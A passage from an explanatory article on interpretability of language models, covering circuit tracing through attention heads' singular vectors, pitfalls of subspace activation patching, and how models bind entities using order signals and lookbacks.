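The attention that s receives depends on its own score and, through softmax, on the scores of all the other positions. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster about the same work, Franco and Crovella replace softmax with a linear quantity they call relative attention, which is the score of s minus the average score of the other positions. Relative attention is positive whenever s receives more than an equal share of the attention.

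Relative attention is linear, so it splits into one contribution per singular direction. The method keeps the smallest set of directions whose contributions reach the total. For example, if the contributions are 5, 3, 1, −1 and −2, the total is 6, and the first two are enough. The method then splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components and selects among them the same way, counting only what each one wrote in the chosen subspace.

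When Franco and Crovella intervened on the selected signals, the model's performance on its task changed, even though the residual stream before and after had a very high cosine similarity. By repeating the trace from head to head, they found circuits that performed comparably with those from earlier methods, and they needed no patching or second prompt to do it. They also found signals that control attention sinks, which are positions that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content.

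### Do signals lie along singular vectors?

SVD always returns directions at right angles to each other. A model's signals need not be arranged that way, though there is some evidence that they often are. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that the signals between GPT-2 Small's heads in IOI very often occupy only a few of a head's singular vectors.

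Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, looked for the reason in a toy model. They trained 20 features to share 10 dimensions, along with one head meant to attend when the query token contains one particular feature and the key token contains another. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. The other features had become orthogonal to both. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all the relevant features still aligned with singular vectors.

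They also proved that a head trained to detect one pair has singular vectors proportional to Σ_X⁻¹x and Σ_Y⁻¹y, where x and y are the two features, and Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how all the query-side and key-side features are spread out. The singular vectors match x and y exactly if the features are spread equally in every direction, but tilt away from x and y if the features are bunched together.

Nobody can observe the features directly in real models, so the researchers tested an indirect prediction. If signals align with singular vectors, a few terms should account for most of an attention score. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. This supports using singular vectors as candidates, but a particular signal may still lie at an angle to a singular vector or be spread over several.

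### A more precise trace

The 2025 method chooses directions and components separately. If it selects five directions and ten components, it treats each component as writing in all five directions, even if that component writes in only one. ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), instead considers every component-direction pair. It also uses the real softmax in place of relative attention. It ranks the pairs by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them in order, largest effect first, until the weight falls below a threshold.

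The resulting IOI circuits were much smaller:

| Model | Components, 2025 method | Components, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the signals used a single singular direction. Removing some of them often reduced performance on IOI, even though the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after removal was close to 0.99. But the selection rule is based only on attention, so a signal can meet it and still have no effect on the answer.

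Franco, Rohr and colleagues compared IOI circuits for the two orders of names. The signals that name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 Small received on its query side were very different for the two orders, with a negative cosine similarity between them. This fits the earlier finding that opposite ends of one line make the head avoid different names.

They also had a language model describe each signal from the text where it was strongest. For the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attended to "Kelly" because the two signals matched. When the indirect object came first, the language model gave vaguer descriptions, such as a token that completes a structure. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the descriptions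 fitted their signals' strongest examples significantly better than random text, but in Gemma-2 2B only 31% did. The descriptions are therefore guesses at what the signals mean, and a patch that swaps the order of the names would test them better.

### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds information about position to each token's vector before the first layer. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If R_i is the rotation at position i, the score becomes

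(R_i W_Q x_i) · (R_j W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j

The matrix in the middle now depends on the distance between the two positions, so there is no single QK matrix to decompose. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation, and each position adds 90 degrees of rotation. Their dot product is 1 at distance 0, 0 at distance 1 and −1 at distance 2. The same signals can raise or lower the score depending on their distance.

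Merullo and colleagues name this as a limitation of their query and key scores. Value composition isn't affected, because RoPE doesn't rotate values. They suggest scoring an earlier head against W_Q or W_K alone, but didn't try it. Such a score wouldn't depend on position, because rotation preserves length. But it would measure only how strongly the earlier head changes the query or key, not whether the change produces a match.

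ACC++ moves the rotation from the weights to the token vectors. If W_Q has full rank, there is a residual-stream vector that W_Q maps to the rotated query, and the same holds for W_K and the rotated key. Replacing x_i and x_j with these vectors gives the correct score with the ordinary W_QᵀW_K, so each head has one matrix and one set of singular vectors for all positions. A similar change to the token vectors handles models that add bias terms to queries and keys.

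This solves the problem for tracing a particular prompt, where the positions are known, but it doesn't fully restore a composition score computed from weights alone. Although an earlier head writes along a fixed line, RoPE changes how that line affects the later head's score at each position, so the researcher would still have to choose a distance or average over several distances.

### Computations that span several heads

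All of these decompositions work within a single head, but a model can spread a computation across several. In the Laundry List task, for example, one head's line was too limited to select an object, but three heads together could.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose a layer's weights without separating its heads. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix in the layer into a sum of rank-1 subcomponents. The layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of all its heads, so one subcomponent can read a single direction from the residual stream and change the queries of several heads at once.

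SVD also splits a matrix into rank-1 parts, but VPD's subcomponents needn't be at right angles and can outnumber the matrix's rank. VPD is trained to explain the model's output on each input with as few subcomponents as possible. The output must also stay the same when an adversary removes any combination of the subcomponents that are supposed to be irrelevant. This test is stricter than removing them all at once, because the effects of removing two wrongly discarded subcomponents together might cancel out.

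Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Subcomponents in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, and the researchers used them to analyse behaviours such as attending to the previous token. In another case, one query subcomponent was active on some copula verbs, the class that includes "is". This subcomponent and a matching key subcomponent together detected "it" followed by such a verb.

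It's hard to say how common computations spread across several heads are in large models, because this model is even smaller than GPT-2 Small and VPD can combine heads wherever that shortens its description. The SVD of one head can recover only that head's part of such a computation. Patching along that part may have little effect even if the direction is right, so the researcher would need to patch the joined activations of all the heads involved.

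## Checking that the model uses the subspace

Patching a subspace can produce the predicted answer on new prompts even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Makelov and colleagues explain how. For a patch along one direction to work, the two runs must differ along that direction, and moving along it must affect the output. In a direction the model normally uses, the variation that separates the two prompts also drives the answer. But DAS trains only on the final answer, so it can find a direction that gets these two properties from unrelated sources.

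One source is a disconnected direction, where activations vary with the input but the variation affects nothing later in the model. The other is a dormant direction, where activations barely vary on normal prompts but moving them would change the output. If v is the sum of the two, the difference between the runs comes from the disconnected part. The patch then moves the activation along all of v, and the movement along the dormant part changes the output.

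### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network takes a number x and multiplies it by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, (x, 0, x). The output is the dot product of the hidden units with w₂ = (0, 2, 1), which is 0 + 0 + x = x.

The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but raising it by 1 would raise the output by 2. The third carries x to the output.

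Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with the direction is 4/√2. Multiplying the direction by this gives (2, 2, 0), and adding that to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1). For any base input x and source input x′, the patched activation is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The patch has the same effect as patching the third unit, although neither of the first two units normally passes anything to the output.

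Other common tests don't reveal the problem here. Patching the complement of (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, −2, 5) and an output of 1, which is the network's base answer, as it would be if the direction carried the whole signal. Erasing the direction gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, the same output as erasing the third unit.

The two parts can have unequal weights. If the direction makes an angle α with the disconnected part, the patch moves the activation along the dormant part by cos α sin α times the difference between the runs. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the difference. A search for the strongest effect should therefore tend towards an equal mixture.

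### An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small

An MLP in GPT-2 Small expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072 hidden activations, applies a non-linear function to each, and maps the result back to 768 numbers with an output matrix, W_out. W_out therefore discards at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. Any direction in the discarded space is disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8 at the last token. It lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the IOI task. Nevertheless, patching a direction that DAS found in its hidden activations weakened the model's preference for the correct name when the source prompt had the names in the other order. Makelov and colleagues then split the direction into the part that W_out discards and the part that it keeps, and patched each separately.

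They ran the same tests on two directions in the residual stream after layer 8, one found by DAS and one from the gradient of the name movers' attention scores. No direction in the stream at that point is one that all later heads ignore. They therefore treated a direction as disconnected if the queries of the three name movers ignore it, which leaves 192 of the 768 dimensions as connected. The FLDDs were as follows:

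| What they patched | MLP layer 8, DAS | Residual stream, DAS | Residual stream, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% | 111.5% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% | 106.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% | 2.2% |
| The whole site | −8% | 123.6% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that W_out discards eliminated more than two thirds of the direction's effect, even though that part does nothing on its own. The two parts of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts. Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. In normal runs, the MLP's output along the gradient direction differed only slightly between the two name orders, but after the patch the difference was large and had the opposite sign.

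The residual-stream directions kept nearly all of their effect. The DAS direction came from the model's answers and the gradient direction from the name movers' attention, yet the two had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in that space.

Overfitting can't explain the MLP result, because it comes from held-out prompts. Using only one dimension doesn't explain it either. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the same MLP gave an FLDD of 62%, but this fell to 17% when the researchers split each basis vector into a discarded part and a kept part and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that all the parts span. The larger subspace contains the smaller one, but patching it replaces the kept parts with their own source values, so differences in the discarded parts can no longer change them. The same procedure in the residual stream changed the FLDD little,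 from 190% to 200%.

In another test, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. To keep the model working, they left the real MLP output in place and added only the change the patch caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than before. A random MLP hasn't learned anything about name order, so the direction's existence depends mainly on where the MLP sits in the model.

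The researchers expect the same problem in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because two conditions for it are usually met. First, W_out has full rank, so for any direction in the stream, some hidden direction writes along it. Second, the hidden activations pick up most of what the stream contains, whether or not the MLP uses it. When the researchers added or subtracted a random direction at 1% of the stream's length, a linear classifier could tell which they had done from the hidden activations 87% of the time.

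They found a stronger version of the effect for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the discarded part or patched the whole MLP activation. They also showed that such patches closely resemble a known method of editing facts with a small change to W_out, which could explain why those edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

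### When a subspace beats its whole site

Patching the DAS direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%). This alone doesn't indicate a problem, because patching the rest of the stream can move the answer the opposite way.

Suppose the original logit difference is 4. If patching the direction lowers it by 5.6 and patching everything else raises it by 0.6, patching the whole stream lowers it by about 5. The FLDD is then 140% for the direction and 125% for the whole stream. With the order-swapped pair, the increase from patching everything else could come from the source run's own answer, "Mary", if other parts of the stream already favour it slightly after layer 8.

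The same argument could be made for the MLP direction, since the rest of the layer might cancel a real signal. So when patching a subspace has a larger effect than patching its whole site, a further test is needed. One such test is to split the direction and remove its disconnected part. After this removal, the residual-stream direction kept about 90% of its effect and the MLP direction kept 29%.

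The residual stream is also a safer place to search than the inside of an MLP. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through the stream there, so no earlier signal can bypass the patch. With a patch inside an MLP, the S-inhibition heads' signal can still reach the name movers through the residual stream, while the patch adds a second, artificial signal.

### Whether heads have the same problem

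The argument about discarded dimensions doesn't apply to a single attention head. In GPT-2 Small, W_O maps the 64 numbers of z to 768, so it could preserve all of them. If it does, changing z in any direction changes the head output, so W_O leaves no direction disconnected. Makelov and colleagues argue only that the problem should be common in MLPs, and they don't discuss what W_O discards, so the rest of this subsection is a derivation, not a result they report.

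A direction v in z can still be disconnected if W_O v has no effect on later components. Exact disconnection seems unlikely, because the researchers found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that leaves the queries of all later heads unchanged. Even for one later head, W_Q W_O is a 64 by 64 matrix, which doesn't have to map any direction to zero.

Near-disconnection is more plausible. Merullo and colleagues found that each S-inhibition head connects to name mover 9.9 mainly through one rank-1 part, so this name mover may respond only weakly to most other directions in z. Suppose the two runs differ by 10 along a direction p that barely affects the name movers, and by 0 along a perpendicular direction q that affects them strongly. Patching along (p + q)/√2 moves z by 5 along q. The name movers then change where they attend, even though this head sends them no signal along q in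 normal runs.

To test for this, a researcher could stack the W_Q matrices of the three name movers and multiply the stack by the earlier head's W_O. The result is a 192 by 64 matrix, and its SVD ranks the directions in z by how strongly they affect the name movers' queries. The researcher can then split v into a part that affects these queries strongly and a part that affects them little, scale each to length one, and patch them separately. There is no natural cutoff between the two, so it's worth trying several. This test covers only the direct route to the queries, and a direction that has little effect by that route could still act through an MLP or another head.

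Joining heads can bring back the dimension problem. The four S-inhibition heads have 256 dimensions in total, which still fit into the residual stream's 768. Thirteen heads have 832, so there must be at least 64 dimensions of the joined space in which the heads' direct contributions to the residual stream cancel out. If the heads are in different layers, components in between may still read an earlier head's contribution before a later head cancels it.

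Subspaces taken from weights are less prone to this problem. Merullo and colleagues selected the subspaces that gave their 97.5% FLDD because a name mover's weights respond to them, so a large disconnected part is less likely. But the weights don't show how much activations vary along a direction in normal runs, so the researcher still has to measure that.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept that such directions will be common in MLPs, but consider them an ordinary part of how networks represent information. The inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, and these can include dimensions that the next matrix discards. A good direction can therefore also have a disconnected part.

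Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of x. Removing the component that w₂ discards from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch along this vector with inputs of 1 and 5, the output is only 1.8. They conclude that the test would reject even the genuine direction.

The calculation doesn't support that conclusion, because the vector's length is only about 0.45. If we scale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that scaling would make the drop larger, but it removes the drop. But scaling also gives an output of 5 for the mixed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The output depends on the hidden units only through their dot product with w₂, so removing the part of each direction that w₂ discards leaves both on the same line.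 The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader doubt about the example.

The choice of basis raises the same doubt. Makelov and colleagues rewrite the network using three other directions at right angles:

| Direction | Activation along it | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | √2 | Carries x |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −3x/√6 | 0 | Disconnected |
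| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | √3 | Dormant |

The network still computes x, but the supposedly illusory direction now carries the signal, and the original third unit is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. Wu and colleagues give two descriptions of how the network copies its input, and the network's behaviour does not favour either one.

Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but they argue that it's meaningful in a real model because a similar change of basis would have to mix the MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream. Heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs, so a description that mixes them would be less natural.

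They also consider whether the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry name order and cancel each other out. A patch that changes only one of them would then reveal a real signal. They find this unlikely, partly because DAS also finds such a direction when the weights are random. The same explanation would also have to apply to every MLP between two communicating components. But they acknowledge that they have no general definition of the true explanation of a model's behaviour.

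Wu and colleagues also regard the MLP direction's interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that FLDD can be about 50% when the probability of the correct name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But that example starts from an almost even choice. The average logit difference in these experiments was about 3.3, so halving it is a substantial change.

Their own results suggest that interchange accuracy is too strict for a single component. When they trained a DAS direction on each head in layer 8 separately, every head scored about 0%, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. These two heads together scored less than 20%, while the combined output of all the layer's heads scored about 48%. If a score of 4.2% means that the MLP direction is irrelevant, then head 8.6 should be irrelevant too, since it scored about 0%.

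Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only make the model return the source answer and might not work for any other fact. This objection doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used separate training and test prompts.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which claim a patch is meant to support. Patching the MLP direction shows that a researcher can influence the answer through that MLP, but not that the MLP passes information about name order to the name movers in normal runs. The other measurements suggest that it doesn't.

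### Activations outside the normal range

The patch in layer 8 worked by pushing the MLP's output to values it doesn't normally take. Grant and colleagues investigated how often interventions produce unnatural activations. They tested moving activations by a difference in means, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. For each method, they measured the earth mover's distance between the altered and natural activations, which is how far one cloud of points must move to match the other. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than samples of natural activations were from each other.

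Unnatural activation values don't necessarily make the results wrong. If W is the next matrix and Wv = 0, adding v to an activation h has no effect on that step, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all later layers by defining the behavioural null space as the set of changes that leave the final output the same for every activation under study. Unnatural values in that space are harmless for claims about the output, but they can still mislead researchers about the layers in between.

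A change can also be harmless because later layers don't respond to its size. If they respond only to a coordinate's sign, a patch that sets it to 9 has the same effect as one that sets it to 2, even if natural values never exceed 3.

Two other cases are harmful. An unnatural activation can produce the predicted answer by triggering a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the MLP experiment. It can also change the model's behaviour in ways that the test prompts don't reveal. Grant and colleagues built synthetic examples of both. Whether a case is harmful depends on the claim. An unusual pathway matters a lot for a claim about the model's normal mechanism, but less for a claim that a researcher can control the answer.

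Checking whether a patched activation is unnatural therefore isn't enough. In the toy network, natural activations always have equal first and third units. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which breaks this pattern just as (3, 2, 1) does. Checking the directions that later components read is more useful. For IOI, a researcher could plot the patched activations along the name movers' gradient direction and compare them with normal runs for both name orders.

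Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding a term to the training loss that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In an experiment with Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the gap without lowering accuracy. They consider it a first step. Even a patched activation that is close to natural ones overall can take an unusual value along the one direction that matters.

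### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Replacing the rotation in DAS with an invertible non-linear map would let researchers find signals that don't lie in a linear subspace, but it would also make success much less informative.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some map will align any network with any algorithm under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
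2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to represent the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the correct answers for the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that an activation identifies its prompt. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the variable that the algorithm needs and put it in the coordinates that the patch swaps. The third assumption means that the inverse map can always return an activation that leads to the predicted answer. Because the map itself can do this computation, the result is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

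Sutter and colleagues tested this on IOI with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, patching the residual stream in the middle layer. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the repeated name came first or second. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy was close to 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The map also worked, though less well, on the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task.

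The 410-million-parameter model started to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map, with eight layers, was almost perfectly accurate before training began and throughout it. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

This is a good reason to restrict the search to linear maps. A rotation can't look up each prompt and compute a separate answer for it, so a successful linear patch is harder to attribute to the map alone. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests they can also compute part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear results better reflect the model, but say they can't justify this formally.

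Restricting the search to linear subspaces also assumes that the model stores the signal linearly, which is often what the experiment is supposed to test. If the model stores the signal non-linearly, a linear search may miss it, so a failed search doesn't show that the signal is absent. The restriction also doesn't prevent the problem that Makelov and colleagues found, since their MLP direction was a one-dimensional linear subspace.

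Testing on new data helps more, because the theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from a limited number of prompts. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned maps had low interchange accuracy on the new names. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear signal, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

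### Checks to run

This order starts with the simpler tests and moves towards those that require more knowledge of the circuit.

1. Patch the whole site on the same prompts. A similar effect is what we should expect if the subspace carries the signal. If the subspace has a large effect and the whole site has almost none, the rest of the activation may be cancelling a real signal, or the subspace may depend on a disconnected part.
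2. Test the subspace on new names, objects and templates. If it fails, the search probably fitted its training prompts. If it succeeds, overfitting is unlikely, but the subspace could still work through a dormant direction.
3. Repeat the search with random weights. If it succeeds when only the patched component has random weights, the result may depend on where the component sits rather than what it computes. If it succeeds when the whole model has random weights, the search method is solving the task.
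4. Split the subspace into the part that later components read and the part that they ignore, then patch each part. If the first part keeps most of the effect, the result doesn't depend on a disconnected direction. If most of the effect disappears, the patch probably needed the ignored part to move a dormant one.
5. Measure activations along the part that later components read, without patching. They should differ with the value of the signal. If they barely differ, the patch is creating a signal that is normally absent.
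6. Find out which components write along the subspace and which respond to it. For name order in IOI, the S-inhibition heads should write the signal and the name movers should change where they attend. If the answer changes but the name movers' attention doesn't, the patch is working by another route.
7. Compare the patched activations with normal ones along the directions that later components read. If the values are normal, the patch is better evidence about how the model usually works. If they are far outside the normal range, the result mainly shows what a researcher can make the model do.
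8. If linear patches fail but the whole-site patch works, try a larger subspace before a non-linear map. A non-linear map that succeeds on new names and fails on a randomly initialised model is some evidence of a non-linear signal. If it also succeeds on the random model, its success on the trained model is not evidence that the model uses the signal.

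## How models record which object belongs where

To answer a question about Box B, a model must record that the jar goes with Box B and not Box A. Researchers call this record a binding. The simplest method would be to copy the word "jar" to the token "B". The model could instead give "jar" and "B" the same label, as a cloakroom puts the same number on a coat and its owner's ticket. The token "B" would then hold the label, not the word "jar". When the question mentions Box B, the model can find the object with the matching label and retrieve its name.

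A patch can distinguish these two possibilities. Suppose the prompt lists the jar before its box, so the activation at "B" could hold a copy of "jar". We replace the activation at "jar" with one for "cup" that has the same label, and freeze the activation at "B". The model should still answer "jar" if it copied the word to "B", and "cup" if it uses labels.

### Labels that work for any word

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, ran tests of this kind on LLaMA-30B. In their main task, the prompt contains a statement that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. They replaced the whole residual-stream vector at a name or a country, in every layer, with the vector from the same place in another prompt. They left the vectors at the other names and countries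 unchanged.

Replacing "France" made the model give the new country's capital for Alice, while it still answered correctly for Bob. Replacing "Alice" with another name is the more informative test, because "France" comes later and could have stored her name. The model linked the new name to Paris, so "France" doesn't depend on a copy of "Alice".

The label could still be the token's position in the prompt. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt altered the rotary position embeddings so that the two names' vectors moved past each other, and did the same for the countries. If position determined the pairs, the answers should have switched. They barely changed for the names and drifted slightly for the countries. The researchers attributed the drift to a general preference for countries that come later.

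They propose that the model adds a vector, called a binding ID, to the vector for each word:

activation = f(word) + b(k)

Here k is the pair's number, and b has one version for names and another for countries. Suppose f gives (4, 0) for "France" and (7, 0) for "Thailand", and the binding IDs are (0, 1) for the first pair and (0, 3) for the second. The activations are then (4, 1) and (7, 3). Adding (0, 2) to the first and subtracting it from the second gives (4, 3) and (7, 1). France now has the second pair's ID, so the model should answer "Paris" when asked about Bob.

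Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs as a difference in class means over 500 samples, then swapped the IDs by adding and subtracting this difference. The table gives the share of answers that match the original pairs, corrected for any general preference among the countries.

| IDs swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
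| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either set of IDs reversed the pairs, and swapping both restored them. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher. The ID swaps, like other edits with class means, are closer to steering the residual stream than to patching a subspace of it.

The IDs also worked across tasks. With three name-country pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the IDs, which reduced accuracy to chance (33%), and then added differences estimated from another task. Accuracy rose to 80% with differences from a task about fruits and 71% with ones from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for differences from the original task. Differences from a task built on short biographies gave only 47%. A vector taken from sentences about shapes is unlikely to contain the name of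 a country, so this is the best evidence that the IDs don't depend on content.

Combinations of binding IDs can also serve as binding IDs. LLaMA-13B's accuracy was high when it was given two IDs that were far apart, but fell towards 50% when they were close together. The interventions worked better in larger models in both families tested, LLaMA and Pythia. In one question-answering task, the model instead binds the two items directly, without a shared ID.

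### A direction for order

In these prompts, the first pair's ID could be an arbitrary label or mean "first". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the ID represents order. They gave Llama 2-7B a thousand prompts from the box task, each with seven objects in seven boxes, and cached the residual stream at the box's letter in the question, such as "Z" in "Box Z contains the". PCA on the middle layers revealed a direction along which the activations were ordered by the box's place in the list, most clearly at layer 8.

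Dai and colleagues then asked about the first box and moved its activation along this direction in equal steps. If the direction carries the order signal, one step should give the second object, two steps the third, and so on. Here are two of their examples:

| Steps | Predicted object, first prompt | Model's answer | Predicted object, second prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone | boot | boot |
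| 2 | map | map | fan | fan |
| 3 | coat | map | crown | crown |
| 4 | string | string | guitar | guitar |
| 5 | watch | watch | bag | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat | watch | watch |

The model skipped "coat" in the first prompt and "bag" in the second. Dai and colleagues suggest this happened because each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. Across the dataset, each object's logit peaked at roughly the predicted number of steps.

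This edits a subspace of the residual stream at one token, but it is steering rather than patching because it uses no activations from a source run. If p is the activation's original coordinate along the direction, the paper's formula and settings change it to 4p + 7.5 × (number of steps), so the edit also multiplies the original coordinate by four. A second version added the average difference within the subspace between, for example, first-place and fourth-place activations, and had similar effects.

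Dai and colleagues made prompts with filler words and irrelevant boxes to separate place in the list from token position. Feng and Steinhardt altered the positions and also found evidence against token position, though only for two pairs. The direction resembles the space that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small's S-inhibition heads, where different regions select different places on a shopping list.

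If the IDs represent order, the difference that Feng and Steinhardt added was between "first" and "second". Their prompts can't be used to distinguish an abstract ID from an order signal, because the two always change together.

### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses order signals, from the start of a prompt to the answer. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to output what one character believes a container holds. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, but Bob didn't see her fill it, so the right answer about his belief is "unknown".

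Researchers found a pattern they call a lookback, in which the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head there turns the pointer into a query, which matches the key made from the address, and the head retrieves the payload.

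For the question about Carla and the cup, the model uses two lookbacks:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the order signals of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which also has its own order signal, "second drink".
3. When it reads the question, it copies the order signals of Carla and the cup to the last token.
4. Heads at the last token match these copies with the ones at "coffee" and retrieve "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
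5. Later heads use "second drink" as a pointer to "coffee" and retrieve the word. This is the answer lookback.

The binding is the set of order signals stored together at "coffee". Nothing in it requires the words "Carla" or "cup".

To test these steps, Prakash and colleagues patched both whole residual vectors and subspaces of them. They found the subspaces by training a mask over the singular vectors of cached activations. Each test used 80 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly.

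The clearest test is of the answer lookback. The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so Carla fills her cup first, with tea. Patching the last token after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the token holds the word by then. Patching the same token between layers 34 and 52 consistently made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the base story. The model doesn't answer "beer" for either story without a patch, so at those layers the last token must hold a pointer to the first drink rather than the word "tea". Patching whole vectors and patching subspaces gave the same results.

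Researchers tested the binding lookback with a source story that had the same words but its two sentences swapped. They replaced the vector at each drink with the vector for the same drink from the source run. The vector at "beer" still represented beer, but it now carried the order signals of the second sentence. Patching in layers 33 to 38 made the model answer "beer" for Carla's cup. A patch that moved only the word would have left the answer as "coffee".

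The researchers also patched the characters and containers. Changing their order signals should change the address and the pointer together, so the two still match and the answer stays the same. When they froze the drink tokens, which also froze the address, patches in layers 20 to 34 switched the answer to the other drink.

A similar mismatch hid a signal in another experiment. Some of the stories say whether one character can observe the other. Prakash and colleagues started with stories in which the character couldn't observe the other and the answer was "unknown". They then patched in whole residual vectors from stories in which the character could. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. If one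 set of tokens holds the address and the other holds the pointer, replacing only one breaks the match. A researcher who patched one token at a time could conclude that the signal had disappeared.

Prakash and colleagues got their main results from stories with two characters and two containers, where an order signal needs only two values. With a longer list, the signal would need more values.

### Three ways to find the answer

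Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether order is enough in lists with up to 20 groups of items. They also considered two other signals. A lexical signal identifies the item named in the question, so the model can look for whatever goes with "Tim". A reflexive signal points to the answer's own token.

The reflexive signal is useful because attention only runs backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can hold a copy of "Tim", so the model can go straight to "tea" when asked "What does Tim love?" To answer "Who loves tea?" the same way, it would need a copy of "tea" at "Tim", which is impossible because "Tim" comes first. Instead, "tea" can hold a pointer to "Tim", which the model retrieves to answer the question.

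The researchers designed prompt pairs in which each signal predicts a different answer. In this example, the base prompt asks what Tim loves and the source prompt asks what Ann loves:

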